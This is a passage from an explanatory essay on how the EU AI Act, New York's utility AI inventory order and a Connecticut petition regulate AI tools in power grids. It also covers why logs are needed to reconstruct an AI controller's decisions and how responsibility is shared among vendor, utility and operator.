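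Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that under the amendment, providers no longer have to use a Commission template for their monitoring plans. Companies now have to support AI literacy among their staff instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it, but the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

For electricity tools under Annex III of the AI Act, the provider assesses whether the system complies before releasing it, and no outside body has to approve it. A provider or deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In a US nuclear plant, by contrast, some equipment changes need a licence amendment first.

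Two of the duties may achieve less than they seem to. Under the article on human oversight, providers must help people stay aware of automation bias, but the students in Skitka and colleagues' study followed wrong advice even though it contradicted their training. The article on logs requires a system to record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation, but it specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A log that recorded each order from a grid controller, without the data behind it, might comply and still be of little use to an investigator. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a power grid, since the investigators of the 2003 blackout published their final report almost eight months after it happened.

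The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which the provider must report within two days. Most blackouts end within hours or days, so a lawyer could argue that they are reversible. A blackout that kills or seriously injures someone, or seriously damages property, would still count under another part of the definition, but the provider would then have up to 10 or 15 days to report it.

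Most tools already in use will stay outside these rules. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a public authority uses the system, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to McCann FitzGerald. It is unclear whether a state-owned grid company such as TenneT counts as a public authority, and when retraining counts as a significant design change. Adding a month of data probably doesn't, but switching to a different type of forecasting model might. The exemption gives companies a reason to put tools into service before December 2027, which works against gradual introduction.

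### New York asks for an inventory

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission (PSC), which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to report on their use of AI. Each company must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols for them, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The PSC will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. The companies must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. State officials call the order one of the first of its kind in the United States.

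The PSC says that utilities increasingly use AI for everyday operations and that a failure could make critical infrastructure less safe and reliable. It lists several risks: fabricated answers, bias, lack of transparency, privacy problems, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and brittleness, meaning that a tool works well until conditions change and then fails badly. Its chairman, Rory Christian, accepts that some uses may benefit customers. The PSC doesn't claim that AI has already caused an outage. It wants to know what the utilities are using before it decides which rules they need.

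The first reports were due within 60 days, by 16 November 2026. Press coverage of the order dates from September, so it is still unclear how complete the first inventories are and how much of them the public will see.

The order uses essentially the same broad definition of AI as the US law that Stewart and colleagues cite, so it could also cover conventional software. One utility might list every forecasting spreadsheet and another only its chatbots, and the PSC would struggle to compare their reports. After the first round, the PSC could fix this by asking for a few standard facts about each tool, such as whether it contains a learned model, who supplied it and whether it can send commands.

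The order would also reveal little about unit commitment or dispatch across the state, because the New York Independent System Operator schedules the large power stations and answers mainly to federal regulators. An inventory from the utilities would show how they predict outages and inspect lines.

### A petition in Connecticut

In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to start a similar review. Keller (2026), writing for Law360, reports that they based the request on statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. Tong says the utilities certainly use AI but that the public can't find out how much.

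The petition asks for details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols for using it, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. It covers customer service, operations, meters, maintenance technology in power plants and third-party vendors. WSHU describes the review as covering the regulator's own use of AI, but Tong's remarks and Keller's account show that it concerns the utilities' use. WSHU mentions no reply from the regulator.

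The questions about human oversight and vendors would make this inventory more useful than a plain list. For example, the regulator could see from the answers about vendors whether several utilities depend on the same supplier's demand forecast.

### Strict duties for a few tools or a list of all of them

In the EU, a utility would probably have no duty to log or monitor a demand-forecasting system, or to tell anyone that it exists. New York requires the utility to list the system, but the order as reported doesn't require it to keep logs, set limits or report failures. For safety components, the EU is stricter. It prescribes safeguards before an accident, while New York has so far asked the company only to describe the ones it has.

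An inventory also covers tools already in use, most of which the EU exempts. It gives the regulator real examples before detailed rules are written, whereas the European Commission has had to use short hypothetical cases to separate high-risk tools from the rest. However, an inventory will not make New Yorkers safer if the PSC files the reports and never follows up. The PSC could reasonably start with a list and then require logs and limits for tools that can send commands or that operators rely on in an emergency. The EU could ask grid companies for a short list of the tools they have classified as not high-risk.

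Utilities can argue that strict rules could delay tools that prevent accidents. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, inspections and mapping and to find equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it already has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late technical standards have made compliance more burdensome than expected. A utility could also object that a detailed public list of its control software would help attackers. Regulators can address this by keeping the sensitive parts confidential. Small companies would still need staff to write the reports.

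A system's classification under the EU AI Act can also depend on how the company describes it. Consolidated Edison says its tool finds faults before they affect public safety, so in the EU it might count as a system that detects dangerous maintenance needs, one of the six safety functions. If the company described the same tool as a way to schedule repairs more cheaply, it would look like optimisation.

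### Reconstructing what the tool did

Rules about responsibility are hard to apply if nobody can establish what happened. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert as saying that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Wilden also reports that outputs that can't be audited are holding back wider use of AI at utilities. Better records could therefore help the companies as well as their regulators.

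An AI tool's actions are harder to reconstruct after an accident than a relay's. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as on the model, which may not give the same answer twice. If a vendor has replaced the model since the accident, running the new one on the old data won't show what the old one would have done.

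In the following example, which is invented, an automatic controller orders 300 MW of extra power when the grid needs 100 MW. A record that contains only the order can't distinguish between these four explanations:

| What a full record shows | Cause | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A meter reading had been frozen for an hour | Bad input | The utility, if the meter was its own |
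| The inputs were right, but the vendor had installed a new model the night before | Faulty update | The vendor, and the utility if it skipped the agreed tests |
| The instructions excluded storms, and the utility had left the tool on during one | Use outside the instructions | The utility |
| The tool proposed 100 MW, and an operator changed the figure to 300 MW | Human decision | The utility, which would then look at the operator's training and information |

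To tell them apart, the utility needs a full log entry for each order, including the model's settings, any limits in force and what the operator saw. It also needs to save the inputs as they arrived, because companies often correct measurements later, and the corrected data would hide the frozen meter. For a numerical tool, these records take little storage. At one megabyte per decision, a controller that acts every 15 minutes would fill about 35 gigabytes a year. The utility or its vendor must also keep the old models in working order.

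A complete record shows what the tool read and did, but not necessarily why. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), Christian Debes, who leads data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, explains how he would investigate a confident wrong answer. His team first asks whether the error arose in training or in use, then checks whether similar inputs produce similar errors. Then it examines why the model was so confident and which inputs influenced the result most. A utility that kept the inputs and the model could do much of this. For example, it could correct the frozen reading and see whether the order fell to 100 MW. Debes says most teams instead log the error and move on because the model usually works.

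He also warns that a company may have to justify to a regulator or a court its use of a system it couldn't explain. If records are poor, the utility can't show that it used the tool carefully, and the vendor can't show that the inputs were bad. Poor records also affect the duty to report. Under the AI Act, a provider has to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case within a deadline. Without a record of the inputs, the provider may only ever suspect that its system was the cause.

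### Vendor, utility and operator

National law, the rules for electricity supply and the contract between vendor and utility mainly determine who pays compensation after a blackout; the AI Act doesn't settle this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a person sues over an injury and the maker fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise, which gives vendors their own reason to keep good records.

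The utility is usually the first to answer to its regulator and customers for an AI tool, even one it bought, as PG&E is at Diablo Canyon. The utility chose the tool, connected it to the grid and decided how much authority to give it. The vendor is responsible for the design, instructions and updates. If the tool is high-risk under the AI Act, the vendor owes these duties directly to the authorities.

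A utility can also become the provider without intending to. Under Article 25, this happens if a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a utility buys a demand-forecasting system for planning purchases and later uses it to decide automatically when to disconnect customers. The utility would then have to meet the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Its contract should require the vendor to supply the information needed for this.

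The operator is in the weakest position of the three and is the easiest to blame, because the last recorded action may be theirs. The AI Act puts its duties on the company that uses the tool, not on the employee who watches it. It makes sense to hold an operator responsible for ignoring a clear warning or breaking a known procedure, but not for missing one bad order among dozens that nobody had time to check. Investigators therefore need to know what was on the screen, how much time there was to react and whether the company's rules allowed the operator to switch the tool off.
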